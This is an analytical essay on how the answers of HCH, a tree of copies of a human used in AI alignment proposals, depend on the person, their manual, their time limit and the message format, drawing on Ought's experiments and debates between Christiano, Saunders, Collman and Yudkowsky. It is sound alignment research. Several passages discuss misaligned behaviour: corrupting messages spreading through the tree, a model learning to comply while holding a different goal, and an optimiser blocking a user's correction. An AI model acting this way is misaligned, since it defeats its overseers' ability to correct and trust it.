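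Mentioning both the deaths and the lives saved in one question also affects the answer, even though it seems fairer. Gaines included such a version, and people chose the certain option more often under it than under either of the one-sided versions.

Another option is to ask whether a wording is misleading before relying on the answer. Holmes and colleagues asked their readers which part of the report had influenced them most. Among those who pointed to the sentences comparing girls and boys, 51% said boys were naturally better when boys came second, and 29% said so when girls came second. Among everyone else, the figures were 77% and 35%. The wording therefore had about half as much effect on people who recognised its influence. In a second experiment, where the groups had no stereotype attached, recognising the influence made no such difference. People seem to resist a hint when they have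 some other reason to reject it, and Hugh has no such reason to distrust the word "satisfied".

The answer to the check may also depend on its wording. "Is this wording fair?" and "Is this wording misleading?" may get inconsistent answers, much as "allow" and "forbid" did for Rugg. Ought suggests letting a copy look up the questions above his own, for example to find out which unit of measurement would be most useful. This or follow-up messages could supply some of the missing context, but the copy would still have to decide what to ask about the context and how to word it.

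Hugh could also standardise his questions, for example by always giving rates per 1,000 patients, stating both how many were satisfied and how many were not, and adding the usual rates for similar operations. The usual rates would probably help most, because without them readers guess what is usual from the wording. These rates need to come from data. Leong and colleagues' second group of students had a typical rate to compare with, but it was a guess by someone who had read a one-sided description.

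A standard form would stop the answers from changing with Hugh's choice of phrase, but it would have its own effects, since even a list of possible answers can influence people. In another of Klein and colleagues' replications, participants chose from a set of ranges to report how much television they watched. Fewer reported more than two and a half hours a day when that was the top of the scale than when it was near the bottom (d = 0.49). Hugh would also have to decide whether dry eyes count as harm, and he might well send that question to a copy. If a manual prescribes the form, whoever writes the manual makes many of these choices for him.

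## How instructions and training change what the human computes

Besides fixing the form of Hugh's questions, a manual can tell him which subquestions to ask, when to stop splitting and how to combine the replies. The more it prescribes, the less the answers depend on who he is. In 2019 William Saunders, a researcher behind Ought's experiments, described three things that "the human" in HCH might be. He thought that people who pictured only the simplest would have the wrong reasons for expecting HCH to be safe.

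### A worker, a table and a manual

In the simplest version, the human is an ordinary worker, Bob, who finds jobs on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Bob gets a question of reasonable length, thinks briefly, sends subquestions to other workers and writes an answer. He relies on his own judgment, and the quality of his answer depends on what he happens to know. The case for safety is that he means well and reasons with ordinary human concepts, and that other people can monitor his messages because he writes them in plain language. Saunders thinks a tree of Bobs might be safer than a computation without people, but he would find it hard to trust the tree as it grew, because it might hand control to some unsafe process, deliberately or by accident. For example, if another worker recommends running a program that nobody in the tree understands, Bob can't work out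 whether to run it from good intentions alone.

In another version, "the human" in HCH is a call to a lookup table instead of a worker. A team of AI safety researchers, led by Alice, writes down 100 million queries that they claim capture all human reasoning, along with the subquestions for each query and some simple code to combine the replies. Competence and safety come from the team's preparation, which may include proofs about the system and demonstrations that it works. At one minute per entry, a hundred people working full time would need about eight years. Because the team makes its judgments before anyone asks a question, they could argue over a doubtful entry for as long as they liked, which Bob can't do. But if an entry involves weighing a risk of complications against money and time, it uses the team's weights, unless the question includes Hugh's preferences.

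The third version puts a person back. Alice's team writes an overseer's manual on how to split questions corrigibly, which means, roughly, in a way that helps the user and keeps the user in control. Bob studies and applies the manual, and the team checks his work. The team has also run many experiments with people like Bob, so it knows what sort of answers he will write. Saunders describes this Bob as a compressed lookup table, necessary only because the full table is too large to write down. Similarly, nobody could list the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but we can train people to translate any of them. Bob still relies heavily on his command of language, and he uses his own judgment where the manual leaves gaps. But his method comes from the manual, and the case for safety rests on the team's preparation, including its ability to predict him.

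In the notation HCH(h, i, t, m), nearly everything depends on h, the person, when the human is a crowd worker. With the manual, much of that dependence shifts to i, the instructions. The table's entries depend on which team wrote them and how long it took, even though nobody thinks while the tree is running.

The table and the manual differ less when messages are short. Christiano worries that some text, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, could corrupt one copy, who would then pass it on to others. As Saunders explains in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Christiano proposes to let each copy read only messages from a limited set, which designers can check for such attacks. He guessed that a set of 10⁸ messages (about 10 words each in typical English) would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ (about 38 words each) probably unsafe.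 Saunders points out that a record of what a person does with every message in a finite set could replace the person. So a tree of people restricted in this way can't do any task that a tree of lookup tables can't do.

Any limit on length makes the set finite, even for the gigabyte files in Christiano's account of considered judgment, but it matters more whether people could build and inspect the table. They perhaps could if messages were limited to ten words, and the manual would then be an easier way to specify the entries. They couldn't do this for gigabyte files, where much more depends on what Bob does in cases the manual doesn't cover.

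### How much the manual must cover

A reader of Saunders's account objected that the table and the manual give up part of what had made people optimistic about Christiano's approach. The reader quoted Daniel Dewey, who had liked the approach because the AI would learn to reason in ways that people endorse, so researchers would not have to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before they built the system. With a table, researchers would have to do this after all, and the same is true of a manual to the extent that Bob merely unpacks a table.

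Saunders agreed to some extent. He replied that Bob can still notice a typo and answer the intended question, which a table could not do, although he has little chance of doing so when messages are very short. The team could also add entries for misspelled questions, or a thousand questions that check whether something has gone wrong. He thought this might be easier than the formal approach, but it would still need some way to correct every kind of faulty reasoning. Typos are an easy case, because Bob knows how to spell. He is much less likely to notice a mistake about probability or ethics if he and the manual's writers share it.

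Some knowledge can't be written down. Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, gives the example of an expert translator, who can't state most of what she knows and can use it only when she sees a sentence and its context. If the sentence is split among several copies of her, that knowledge is lost. Understanding what a user wants may be similar, because people draw on a sense of what others are like that they can't fully explain. In the discussion, Saunders answered that Bob would not have to work out in fifteen minutes how to spot an ambiguous request, because a community of AI researchers could spend a long time preparing training for him and his assistants. Wei Dai replied that if Bob can't use his native abilities on small inputs, the training amounts to a hand-written algorithm run by "human transistors", which a computer could execute instead.

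One answer is that instructions in plain language are easier to write than a formal algorithm, though harder to verify. For example, the manual might tell a worker to ask a separate question about each possible meaning of an ambiguous word. A program could do the same with a dictionary, but if no dictionaries existed, preparing a person would take much less effort than producing a dictionary. Wei Dai was not satisfied, since dictionaries do exist. But there is no existing list of the complications a patient would mind, and Hugh's copies can name some of them without any preparation.

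An example of Christiano's from the same discussion suggests that safety and competence are hard to separate, so a manual that covered only safety and left competence to Bob would still have to say how to word ordinary questions. A worker who wants to know what to do for a user might ask "What are the user's values?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Christiano says that the second question is never going to be robustly corrigible. It directs the tree to optimise an estimate of the user's values, and if the estimate is wrong, the best behaviour according to it may be to prevent the user from correcting it. Christiano would have the worker ask what to do given that V is the worker's best guess about the user's values. A copy who asks what is best according to Hugh's values might recommend the surgery, while one who remembers that V is a guess might first check how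 much Hugh minds glare at night. Christiano would apply the same care to making toast, and have workers ask for the pros and cons of a method along with the fastest one.

The manual only has to work for the people who supply the training data. Hubinger notes that only they need to be able to split hard tasks, and that designers can select and train them, so an experiment on untrained workers can't settle whether HCH is capable enough. On safety, he grants that the people in the tree might carry out a misaligned policy, by accident or on purpose. He also allows that some problems might need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, and a manual on splitting questions probably wouldn't provide them.

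### Judging film reviews one step at a time

We need experiments to find out how people behave under a given set of instructions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* makes this point about methods that learn from human reasoning in general, because nobody knows how those methods behave with real people in realistic situations. Ought reports one such experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), where people judged arguments about film reviews and each judge saw only one step.

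For each argument, an expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert thought was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a tree of supporting evidence, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. A tree of depth 0 contained only the claim. At depth 1, the judge also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotations. One judge might see a subclaim and its quotations, while another saw the main claim and had to assume that all the subclaims were true. Judges gave each step a probability from 0% to 100%.

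At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. To decide whether a step passed, Ought took a percentile of the judges' probabilities, such as the median, and compared it with a threshold. It chose the percentile and threshold separately for each depth after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

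| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. At depth 0 the judges were guessing, with a median probability of 50% for both true and false claims. Evidence helped, and the method was good at rejecting false claims, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. The results don't establish that depth 2 is better than depth 1. Some depth-2 judges had more text to read, up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges had 200 characters of supporting quotations.

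Ought had expected that combining several judgments would smooth out occasional errors, but judges gave widely varying probabilities that the same step was valid. They also tended to believe what they read, and the average probability was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Some true claims convinced nearly all the judges, but there was no false claim that nearly all of them rejected.

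Ought expects that different guidelines for participants, larger trees and more kinds of evidence would improve the results. Its analysis of the errors gives some support for changing the guidelines. It examined nine false claims that were accepted under one rule, and in eight of them the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. In one tree, the subclaims established that a reviewer was excited to see a banned film spread and that the film made political statements. The main claim, that the reviewer was glad the political statement had spread, doesn't follow from these. An instruction to ask what is missing might have helped, and Ought lists better instructions and training as one remedy. But seven of those eight trees also had steps that Ought considered too complex, so smaller steps might have helped just as much.

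The experiment can't settle this because Ought did not compare guidelines. According to the appendix, the instructions changed slightly during data collection in response to feedback. One change gave judges more specific instructions for when they had already seen another part of the same tree. Ought didn't think these changes meaningfully affected the results, but nobody can estimate their effect because it didn't assign judges to the old and new versions at random. Ought also suggests in the appendix that the high variance means the task was not clear enough to participants. That is plausible, but people who understand a task perfectly can still disagree about an ironic sentence in a film review. To separate these explanations, Ought would have to randomly assign different guidelines to judges doing the same steps, and ask some judges to repeat steps they had forgotten. Copies of Hugh would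 not differ in background as Ought's judges did, so only the repeated judgments would show how much disagreement to expect within a tree.

Ought varied the rule for combining replies, which a manual for HCH would have to specify. At depth 2, one rule accepts a claim if almost the lowest probability any judge gave exceeds 29%. Ought's reported precision and recall imply that this rule accepts ten claims, nine of them true, and that a rule requiring the median to exceed 75% also accepts ten, but only six of them true. Both rules use the same answers from the judges. Whoever combines those answers could follow either rule conscientiously, and neither is obviously unreasonable in advance.

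### Whether people would follow it

Ought could apply its combining rule mechanically, but Bob has to decide to follow his, and some instructions would ask him to set aside his own opinion. In 2020, abramdemski's *How should AI debate be judged?* raised the question for debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue and a human judge picks the winner. Christiano suggested that the judge should make a best guess when the time limit is zero, but in longer debates should assume that the debater could have defended any unchallenged statement, however doubtful it sounds.

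In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, Joe Collman asks when a judge would obey such instructions. He imagines a debate over the question "What is 2 + 2?" One debater answers 4. The other describes something the judge could do at once to reduce the risk of human extinction, and argues that rewarding this answer will encourage more like it. The instructions say to pick the better answer to the question, but a judge who cares about consequences may well pick the second debater. Collman compares this to people in a burning building who have asked what time to have lunch. He is more than 99% confident that the problem arises with perfect debaters and human judges who care about consequences. He is about 70% confident that he hasn't overlooked a trivial fix and that designers can't safely ignore the problem in practice.

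A commenter objected that the judge can use the advice about extinction whichever answer wins, and that if rewarding non-answers is bad policy, a rational judge would know that and stick to the question. Collman replied that the vote still affects what the system learns to say next, that real judges have inconsistencies a debater can exploit, and that people can't make binding commitments in advance. He doubts we could find a judge who follows rules whatever the consequences, and he wouldn't want a powerful system to reason with such a person's values.

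Collman considers the argument less clear-cut for HCH, where nobody competes for Hugh's vote. But in a separate discussion of HCH, he gives a contrived example that needs no debaters. In it, someone asks Hugh for the capital of France, and Hugh knows that answering "42" will save the world and that any other answer will doom it. Hugh will answer 42, and so will HCH if it works as intended. Hugh is an agent with values, and Collman has seen no argument that designers could turn him into a tool without losing the alignment they wanted.

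In a milder case, the manual might tell a copy in the surgery tree to report which factors a clinical trial mentions, and the copy might discover that the journal has retracted the trial. Hugh would want to know, so a good copy reports the retraction even though the manual doesn't provide for it. Designers want Bob to depart from the manual in cases like this and follow it in others, but they can't list every case of either kind. Collman adds that a model trained on people who always followed their rulebook may not learn to always follow it. If the training examples contain no strong reason to break the rules, they don't determine what the model should do when there is one.

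Christiano thinks this is mostly not a major issue. In his reply to Collman, he describes H as an actual process rather than a person isolated from the world. The process is much like existing work with outside contractors, who discuss the labelling with each other and with the people designing the model. If a model's outputs started to include bribes or threats to contractors, the staff would flag that model, talk through the tricky cases and coach the contractors. He also expects H to make few value judgments, because the contractors mostly help construct a process that responds sensibly to evidence. He thinks contractors can easily diverge systematically from what they were asked to do, and that this can be worse than random error, but he also thinks staff can monitor it.

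Collman conceded that he had been thinking too much about an isolated human, and elsewhere he recommends reading H as "human process". But he thought a significant issue remained, because if contractors give direct answers only to keep their jobs, a model that learns from them may learn to comply while having a different goal. He also argued that every decision about what to write in a free-text answer is implicitly a value judgment.

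Christiano's answer is convincing as a description of how to collect training data. Contractors who answer ordinary questions in an office have little reason to ignore them, and if they do, someone will probably notice. The answer applies less well to HCH as a definition, where a copy may be able to call on a billion days of other people's work. Collman notes that we can't infer what a person would do with a trillion dollars from what they do without it. Including the office in the definition also means that more has to be specified. If H is a department with supervisors and a way of settling disagreements, then the surgery tree contains nine copies of the department, and Hugh's answer may depend on who was in charge.

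### Who writes the manual

Alice's team decides what Bob's manual says, but the team's decisions depend on the same kinds of settings as Bob's answers. Somebody chose the team's members, told them what the manual was for and gave them a deadline. If they followed a second manual on how to write the first, what it told them would also depend on the people who wrote it.

One could ask HCH to write its own manual by requiring a manual M such that a tree whose copies follow M answers "What should the manual say?" with M. This is again a fixed-point equation, and it has bad solutions, because any manual satisfies it if it instructs every copy to reproduce the manual word for word when asked that question, whatever else it contains. Numbering the drafts avoids this circularity. People write draft 0, a tree that follows draft 0 writes draft 1, and so on up to an agreed number. If the questions within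 each tree are also well-founded, the last draft is uniquely determined, but it depends on draft 0, the number of rounds and the wording of the request. For example, a tree asked "What should the manual say?" is more likely to write a new manual than one asked "What is wrong with this manual?", which is more likely to make small corrections.

A commenter on Saunders's post proposed a single step of this kind. People who can read long messages would form one tree and write the rules for a second tree, whose members see only very short messages. This might help if unaided people aren't clever enough to write those rules. Another commenter objected that if some text corrupts the first tree, that tree could hide the same text in the rules, where the people checking them would read it. The reply was that a tree of 10¹⁵ people might be large enough to write good rules and still small enough to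 escape corruption, even if a tree of 10²⁰ people would be corrupted. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured how the risk grows with size.

Training adds a further limit. In Wei Dai's discussion, Christiano notes that iterated amplification would be mostly trivial if the tree could use any ability to reach an answer. The copies could do all the research needed to build an aligned AI and then let that AI decide. A real system has to learn each intermediate ability before using it, so a model that is to write its own manual must be good at writing manuals early in training, when it may barely be able to follow one.

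So people outside the tree have to write the first draft, and they would have to know what to put in it. It would contain things like Christiano's advice about the user's values. When he first gave that example, Wei Dai and Saunders misunderstood it, and Wei Dai estimated that more than 80% of readers had probably been confused too. Christiano agreed that it was confusing, but said he couldn't write the sentence well because he didn't know exactly what the overseer should do to be corrigible. He suspected that they had misunderstood his correction as well.

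## How the minutes allowed change what the tree can do

The time allowed, t in HCH(h, i, t, m), affects how much difference Bob's instructions can make. If they tell him to ask for the usual rates, look for missing evidence and check every reply, he can do all of that in an afternoon, but in 90 seconds he will probably do whatever occurs to him first.

Christiano and Ought have used very different values of t. On Arbital, Christiano gives himself "a few days" and later mentions two. *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019) uses four time budgets: eight hours as a realistic limit, one day "for concreteness", an hour for experiments with people, and twenty seconds for a small example. Ought's taxonomy gives each worker 15 minutes, but its experiments allowed ten minutes in one case and 90 seconds in another. Even at eight working hours a day, two days is 640 times as long as 90 seconds.

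Twenty seconds can be enough for a simple question. In Christiano's example, someone wants to know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. They ask how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre. The replies are 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, so they answer that sugar is about six times more soluble. This works because the question is short, the way to split it is obvious and the replies are easy to compare. A question about laser eye surgery is longer and harder to split, and the replies are harder to compare.

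Short time limits are attractive because iterated amplification learns from examples that real people supply. Ten thousand examples take 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each, but 160,000 hours at two working days each, or about 80 years of one person's full-time work.

### Where the time goes

A copy has to read the question, decide how to split it, word the subquestions, read the replies, check them and write an answer. Some of this takes the same time whatever the budget. Suppose a copy needs eight minutes to read a question and the material that comes with it. Cutting the budget from twenty minutes to ten then cuts the time left for everything else from twelve minutes to two. If the reading takes longer than the budget, adding copies doesn't help, because each one is still reading when the time runs out.

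The time budget also limits how many copies Hugh can usefully consult. Ought imagines someone who has 15 minutes and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. If they use all 100, they have nine seconds per task to write the question and read the reply. That may be enough time for looking up prices, but not for judging arguments.

More time can change the answer even if nobody makes a mistake. With a day instead of 15 minutes, the third copy in the surgery tree might have asked whether his eyesight would keep changing, or how patients felt ten years later, before recommending the operation. A copy with only 15 minutes would reasonably leave those questions out.

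### Whether there is a threshold

On Arbital, Christiano concedes that HCH would do little for a four-year-old, then adds that his own considered judgment wouldn't be reasonable either if he had a few seconds to answer instead of a few days. This raises a worry about the definition as a whole, because if it fails for a less capable version of him, a more capable version might conclude that it had failed for his present self too.

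Christiano replies that there may be a threshold of ability and time above which a reasoner with copies of itself can reach whatever a better reasoner could. He calls this property universality, and thinks there is a good chance that an adult with a few days has it. An adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the answer. A four-year-old wouldn't think to ask, and an adult with a few seconds couldn't take in the answer. He expects the child would play chess terribly even with the oracle's help, while an adult would probably play perfectly. Once the adult has time to ask about every legal move, an extra hour makes no difference.

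If universality holds generally, the exact budget above the threshold matters little for what a tree can do. A tree of people with an hour each could do whatever a tree of people with a week each could do, although it might need many more copies. The two trees might still give different answers, because even if both could find every argument for and against surgery, they might stop looking at different points or weigh the arguments differently. For a close decision like Hugh's, t could therefore matter even well above the threshold.

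Christiano suggests that a threshold might come from the way people correct errors. He writes that the critical question is whether a checking step introduces more errors than it fixes. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If checkers with an hour each correct 50 of these and spoil 10 good answers, 60 are wrong afterwards, and further checks may reduce the number again. If checkers with one minute each correct 10 and spoil 30, 120 are wrong, and Hugh would have done better to leave the answers alone. In this example, the threshold at which checking becomes worthwhile lies somewhere between a minute and an hour.

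Christiano admits that without a threshold, the child's failure strongly suggests that adults will get wrong answers too. He thinks this might be acceptable, since our considered judgment would probably still be much wiser than we are. That is a fair defence of HCH as a source of better advice, but a weaker one of HCH as a definition of the right answer, because without a threshold every increase in t might improve the result, with no natural place to stop.

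*Capability amplification* uses the term "obstruction" for what would count against universality. An obstruction divides all possible question-answering policies into a lower and a higher group, such that no amount of help from copies can make a policy in the lower group as good as one in the higher group. Christiano finds one candidate especially interesting: concepts that are slightly too complicated for any single copy to understand in the time it has. *Towards formalizing universality* raises the same question about teams of people, which is whether a large enough team can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning or whether some kinds of reasoning work but humans fundamentally can't understand them.

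The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is a hard case for universality. Someone gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. A tree of copies with a few minutes each could solve this by brute force. The puzzle requires that x² = n(n + 1)/2, so each copy could take one value of n and check whether the right-hand side is a perfect square. The copy with n = 288 would find x = 204. But Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, which is a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction and so on. It solved the whole class of such problems. He said he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the question.

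*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* accepts that people can verify results like Ramanujan's by breaking the reasoning into explicit steps, since later mathematicians have confirmed most of his. It questions whether explicit steps could reproduce the intuition that found them. A commenter added that a tree might have to work out how an AI with such intuitions reasons, and that the effort could grow much faster than the AI's own computation. If so, HCH might be universal in principle but still need an impossibly large tree.

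### A billion days, one day at a time

In the ten-level tree that cousin_it described to paulfchristiano, each person has one day and can ask ten questions. The tree contains 1.1 billion days of work (1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹), or about three million years, but each person still has only one day. Nine tenths of the work is done by people at the bottom, who can't consult anyone. A line from Hugh down to the bottom passes through ten people, so it contains at most ten days of thought.

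Work can also build up from one branch to the next, because Hugh can include the first reply in his second question. If everyone does this, a discovery in one branch can help all the later ones, and the tree can work more like a long series of researchers than a single ten-day project. But each researcher still has only a day to read what the others found, understand it and add something.

A tree can reach the same total thinking time with less time per person. A tree with twelve levels, ten questions per person and 15 minutes per person has at least as much total thinking time as cousin_it's, even if his days have 24 hours. But its longest chain of questions contains three hours of thought instead of ten days. Adding levels easily increases the total, but it doesn't give any one person more time to learn.

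Christiano guessed that this tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it objected that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what people at different levels of the tree would do on a typical day, but nobody answered in the thread.

Christiano had already considered a similar case in an appendix to *Capability amplification*. He imagines people who have never learned calculus and have one day each, but must together write a very good textbook on general relativity. The most natural approaches need at least one person who understands the theory, and a day may be too short for anyone to learn it. The understanding would then have to be spread over many copies, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano writes that this "sounds like a hard problem."

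Parts of it are not so hard. One copy of the human can learn in ten minutes that the rule for slopes turns x² into 2x, and apply it without being fluent in calculus. Another can check the arithmetic, and a third can compare the result with the speed of a falling stone. It is much harder to see that a rule for slopes would be worth having before anyone has one, and then to recognise that it is the right one to use on a problem about gravity. For Christiano's guess to be right, the tree must do this many times, and he doesn't describe how.

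Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and a critic of Christiano's approach, based a challenge on the day limit. He imagined copies of a clever person who knows only arithmetic and can get as far as understanding algebra by the end of the day. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without calculating all of them. He chose this example because, although people can picture a second derivative as acceleration, he knew of no simple everyday metaphor for the whole method that would let someone without calculus use it in an engineering design. Even if one existed, he thought a person who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to invent it.

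Yudkowsky ruled out one kind of solution, in which the copies work through another AI's program step by step. A tree can do this. Christiano points out on Arbital that a copy can carry out one step and ask another copy for the result of the rest. Each step may take only seconds, so a tree can run any program even on a short time budget. But the copies may not have enough time to find the right program or understand what it does.

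Yudkowsky thought this affected safety as well as ability. Well-meaning copies who don't understand Hessian-free optimisation can't tell whether the tree is using it for good or ill, like Bob with the program that nobody understood. Yudkowsky was more comfortable with a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, which he thought could do nice things. He worried about people who last only a day. He understood that limit to come from training, because nobody could collect enough examples that took a month each.

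In reply, Christiano agreed that well-meaning people could together carry out a harmful computation, but he thought that even humans with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He traced the disagreement to how far people can divide up intellectual work, and hoped to settle it by testing simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. Such tests seem the right approach, since Yudkowsky's example shows that no method is obvious but leaves open whether one exists.

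### Whether the clock stops

A limit of "fifteen minutes each" leaves open whether Hugh's clock runs while he waits for a reply. The definition avoids this problem because replies arrive instantly.

If the clock kept running while Hugh waited for answers, the whole tree would have to finish within his 15 minutes. Suppose he asks ten questions, one after another. Each copy then has at most 90 seconds, including the time its own copies take. If each copy also asks ten questions, its copies get at most nine seconds each, and the level below that gets less than one second, so most of the benefit of consulting copies would be lost.

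Real people take time to reply, so Ought considers three ways to run the scheme with them:

1. Stop Hugh's clock while he waits. He can still think during the wait, so he gets more than his 15 minutes. If he waits 15 minutes for each of ten replies, he has two and a half extra hours.
2. Stop the clock and bring in a new worker after each reply. Nobody gets extra time to think, but whatever the previous worker had in mind is lost unless he wrote it down.
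3. Have Hugh write a simple program in advance that combines the replies. He doesn't have to wait, but he can't use his judgment on what comes back.

Ought prefers to bring in new workers, and thinks the loss is probably acceptable if workers can leave notes. In the surgery tree, one worker would write Hugh's first subquestion, a second would read the list of factors and write the second subquestion, a third would read the comparison and write the third, and a fourth would give the answer. If the first worker suspected that the list would leave out recovery time, he would have to say so in a note.

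Ought suggests that it may be simpler to give each worker 15 minutes for a single action, such as asking one subquestion. Hugh's part of the surgery question takes four actions, so it would get up to an hour instead of 15 minutes. For HCH to have a definite answer, we therefore need to specify what starts and stops the clock, as well as the number of minutes.

### What people gain from a few more minutes

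Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues at Oxford and Ought measured how people's answers change with thinking time in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). They wanted to train models to predict slow, careful judgments from quick ones, which are much cheaper to collect. They recruited volunteers on social media who wanted to get better at judging probabilities, and collected more than 25,000 judgments on two tasks.

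In one task, people estimated the probability that a statement about quantities was true, for example that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They couldn't look anything up. They gave a first answer within 15 seconds, then had 60 more seconds to revise it and another 180 to revise it again. In the other task, they judged whether claims by American politicians and journalists were true, and could search the web. They had 30 seconds, then 90 more, then another 360.

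The slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped. Many people began at 50% and became more confident in one direction or the other. Those who were already confident were less likely to change their estimates.

The slow answers were still not very good. Evans and colleagues scored accuracy by squared error, on which someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 and lower is better. One of their models predicted that everybody would give the true answer with complete confidence, so its error equals the error of the slow judgments themselves. It was 0.216 for the estimates and 0.242 for the political claims. After up to eight minutes with a search engine, people did only slightly better on the political claims than if they had said 50% every time. (Squared error penalises confident mistakes heavily, so this doesn't mean that they were right only half the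 time.)

The study probably understates what extra time can do. People could stop early, so some "slow" answers took 30 seconds or less. Evans and colleagues recommend that future studies use tasks that need more thinking and research, where each bit of extra work improves the answer slightly. The same person also gave all three answers to a question, and may have been less willing to change an answer after committing to a quick one. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to different time limits to find out how a Hugh with four minutes differs from one with 15 seconds.

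A small average gain can hide large changes in individual answers. If two people both move from 50% to 90% confidence and only one is right, their average accuracy gets worse, even though both changed their minds considerably. These individual changes matter for HCH because Hugh reads particular replies, not an average over thousands of questions.

### Ten minutes on a program

The people in that study worked alone. In late 2018, Ought tested whether people with very little time could build on each other's work. In its Relay experiment, programmers tackled problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematics and code. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes on a shared document and a shared program, then left both to someone new.

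By the end of the year, 98 people had signed up. They spent about 47 hours making 281 attempts on 40 problems, and solved four. One of these players working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem, so 47 hours would have been enough for at least 30.

This comparison is rough, because Ought didn't have a matched group of people work alone. Some players couldn't have solved these problems even with unlimited time. Each problem also got an average of only 70 minutes of work, so many chains stopped at a point when a single programmer might not have finished either. Relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least for inexperienced players, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

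The details of individual chains are more informative. Players solved one problem in three turns. On another, they made 13 attempts and got an answer that was wrong by about one part in a hundred million. In the longest chain, 41 players worked for almost seven hours in total. They made substantial progress but never found one incorrect line of code, because nobody could understand the problem and the program well enough in ten minutes.

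One player recalled opening a ten-page document that described everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. On a few problems, that player needed the full ten minutes just to read the problem and the notes. Reading time therefore grew as the chain got longer, which could leave later players less time for new work. A chain like this can stop making progress no matter how many people join it.

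The same player made the most progress when there was a clear next step. One problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer could write in ten minutes without knowing what it was for. Ought found three habits that seemed to help: using part of a turn to simplify the notes and plan for the next player, writing tests for each part of the program, and keeping a list of tasks that marked which ones were ready. Ought didn't think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies work best. New players tended to need several attempts before they stopped trying to solve as much as possible themselves and started preparing the problem for others.

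Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, predicted that one of the harder problems would be nearly impossible with ten minutes per person, and that splitting it up would make the work more than 50 times slower. He later said he would have been significantly more optimistic with 30 minutes per person, even on somewhat harder problems. This makes sense if reading the notes takes eight minutes, because each player would then have 22 minutes for useful work instead of two.

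A Relay chain could be harder than HCH because its players were strangers with different skills, while copies of Hugh would know each other's habits. It could also be easier, because Relay players could see the whole problem if they had time to read it, while a copy in HCH may see only a small piece.

Ought's Mosaic experiments were closer to HCH, because participants answered reading comprehension questions by splitting them into a tree. In most sessions each person had about 90 seconds per piece. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. Some of the extra time went on wording questions and reading replies, but Ought also thought the "frantic action" caused by the time limit might be making the problems harder than necessary.

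Ought became more hopeful about limiting how much people could read and write, for example to 400 characters in and 400 out, and it later used this kind of limit in its film-review experiment. The limit still forces people to split the work, because nobody can read the whole problem. A copy could spend an hour thinking about a single paragraph under this limit, but each training example of that kind would then take an hour of somebody's time.

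## Whether letting copies talk to each other removes the dependence

Christiano extended HCH to let copies of Hugh talk to each other, so that a copy can say when a question is badly worded, when there is too little time, or when he doesn't know what Hugh cares about. This helps with all three problems, but the answer then depends on how the conversation goes.

### Weak and strong HCH

In weak HCH, Hugh can ask many subquestions, but each goes to a new copy, who replies once. The surgery tree works this way. Strong HCH, which Christiano introduced in a post of that name, adds follow-up messages. Ought describes them step by step under the name "internal dialog". Hugh starts with a label, @1, for a copy who has read nothing yet. When Hugh sends @1 a question, he gets back a reply and a new label, @2, for the copy after that exchange. If Hugh sends a follow-up to @2, the copy who receives it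 remembers the exchange, and Hugh gets back a reply and the label @3. The old labels still work, so Hugh can return to @2 and ask something else, and the copy who replies will know nothing about the earlier follow-up. Hugh can also send the label @2 to another copy, who can then question @2 himself.

These labels, called pointers, can also stand for data, such as a list of a million items that nobody could read in 15 minutes. A copy can open the pointer and look at a small part, or pass it on unopened. Ought adds pointers to data and pointers to copies as separate steps, so a designer could allow one without the other.

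In weak HCH, the function J takes a question and returns an answer. In strong HCH, it takes a message and the copy's current state, and returns a reply and a new state. The equation is still J = R(J), and it has exactly one solution if every chain of messages must end. Strong HCH can therefore be as well defined as weak HCH, but m, the form of messages, includes more choices, such as how many follow-ups Hugh can send and who can write to whom.

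### Which version people mean

Writers disagree about which version "HCH" refers to. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, notes that most people take it to mean weak HCH, while Christiano now uses it for strong HCH. Some later writers say that the 2016 definition is now called weak HCH, and others say that "HCH" has basically always meant the strong version. Christiano's 2016 post describes only questions and answers, but the republished version begins by referring readers to strong HCH.

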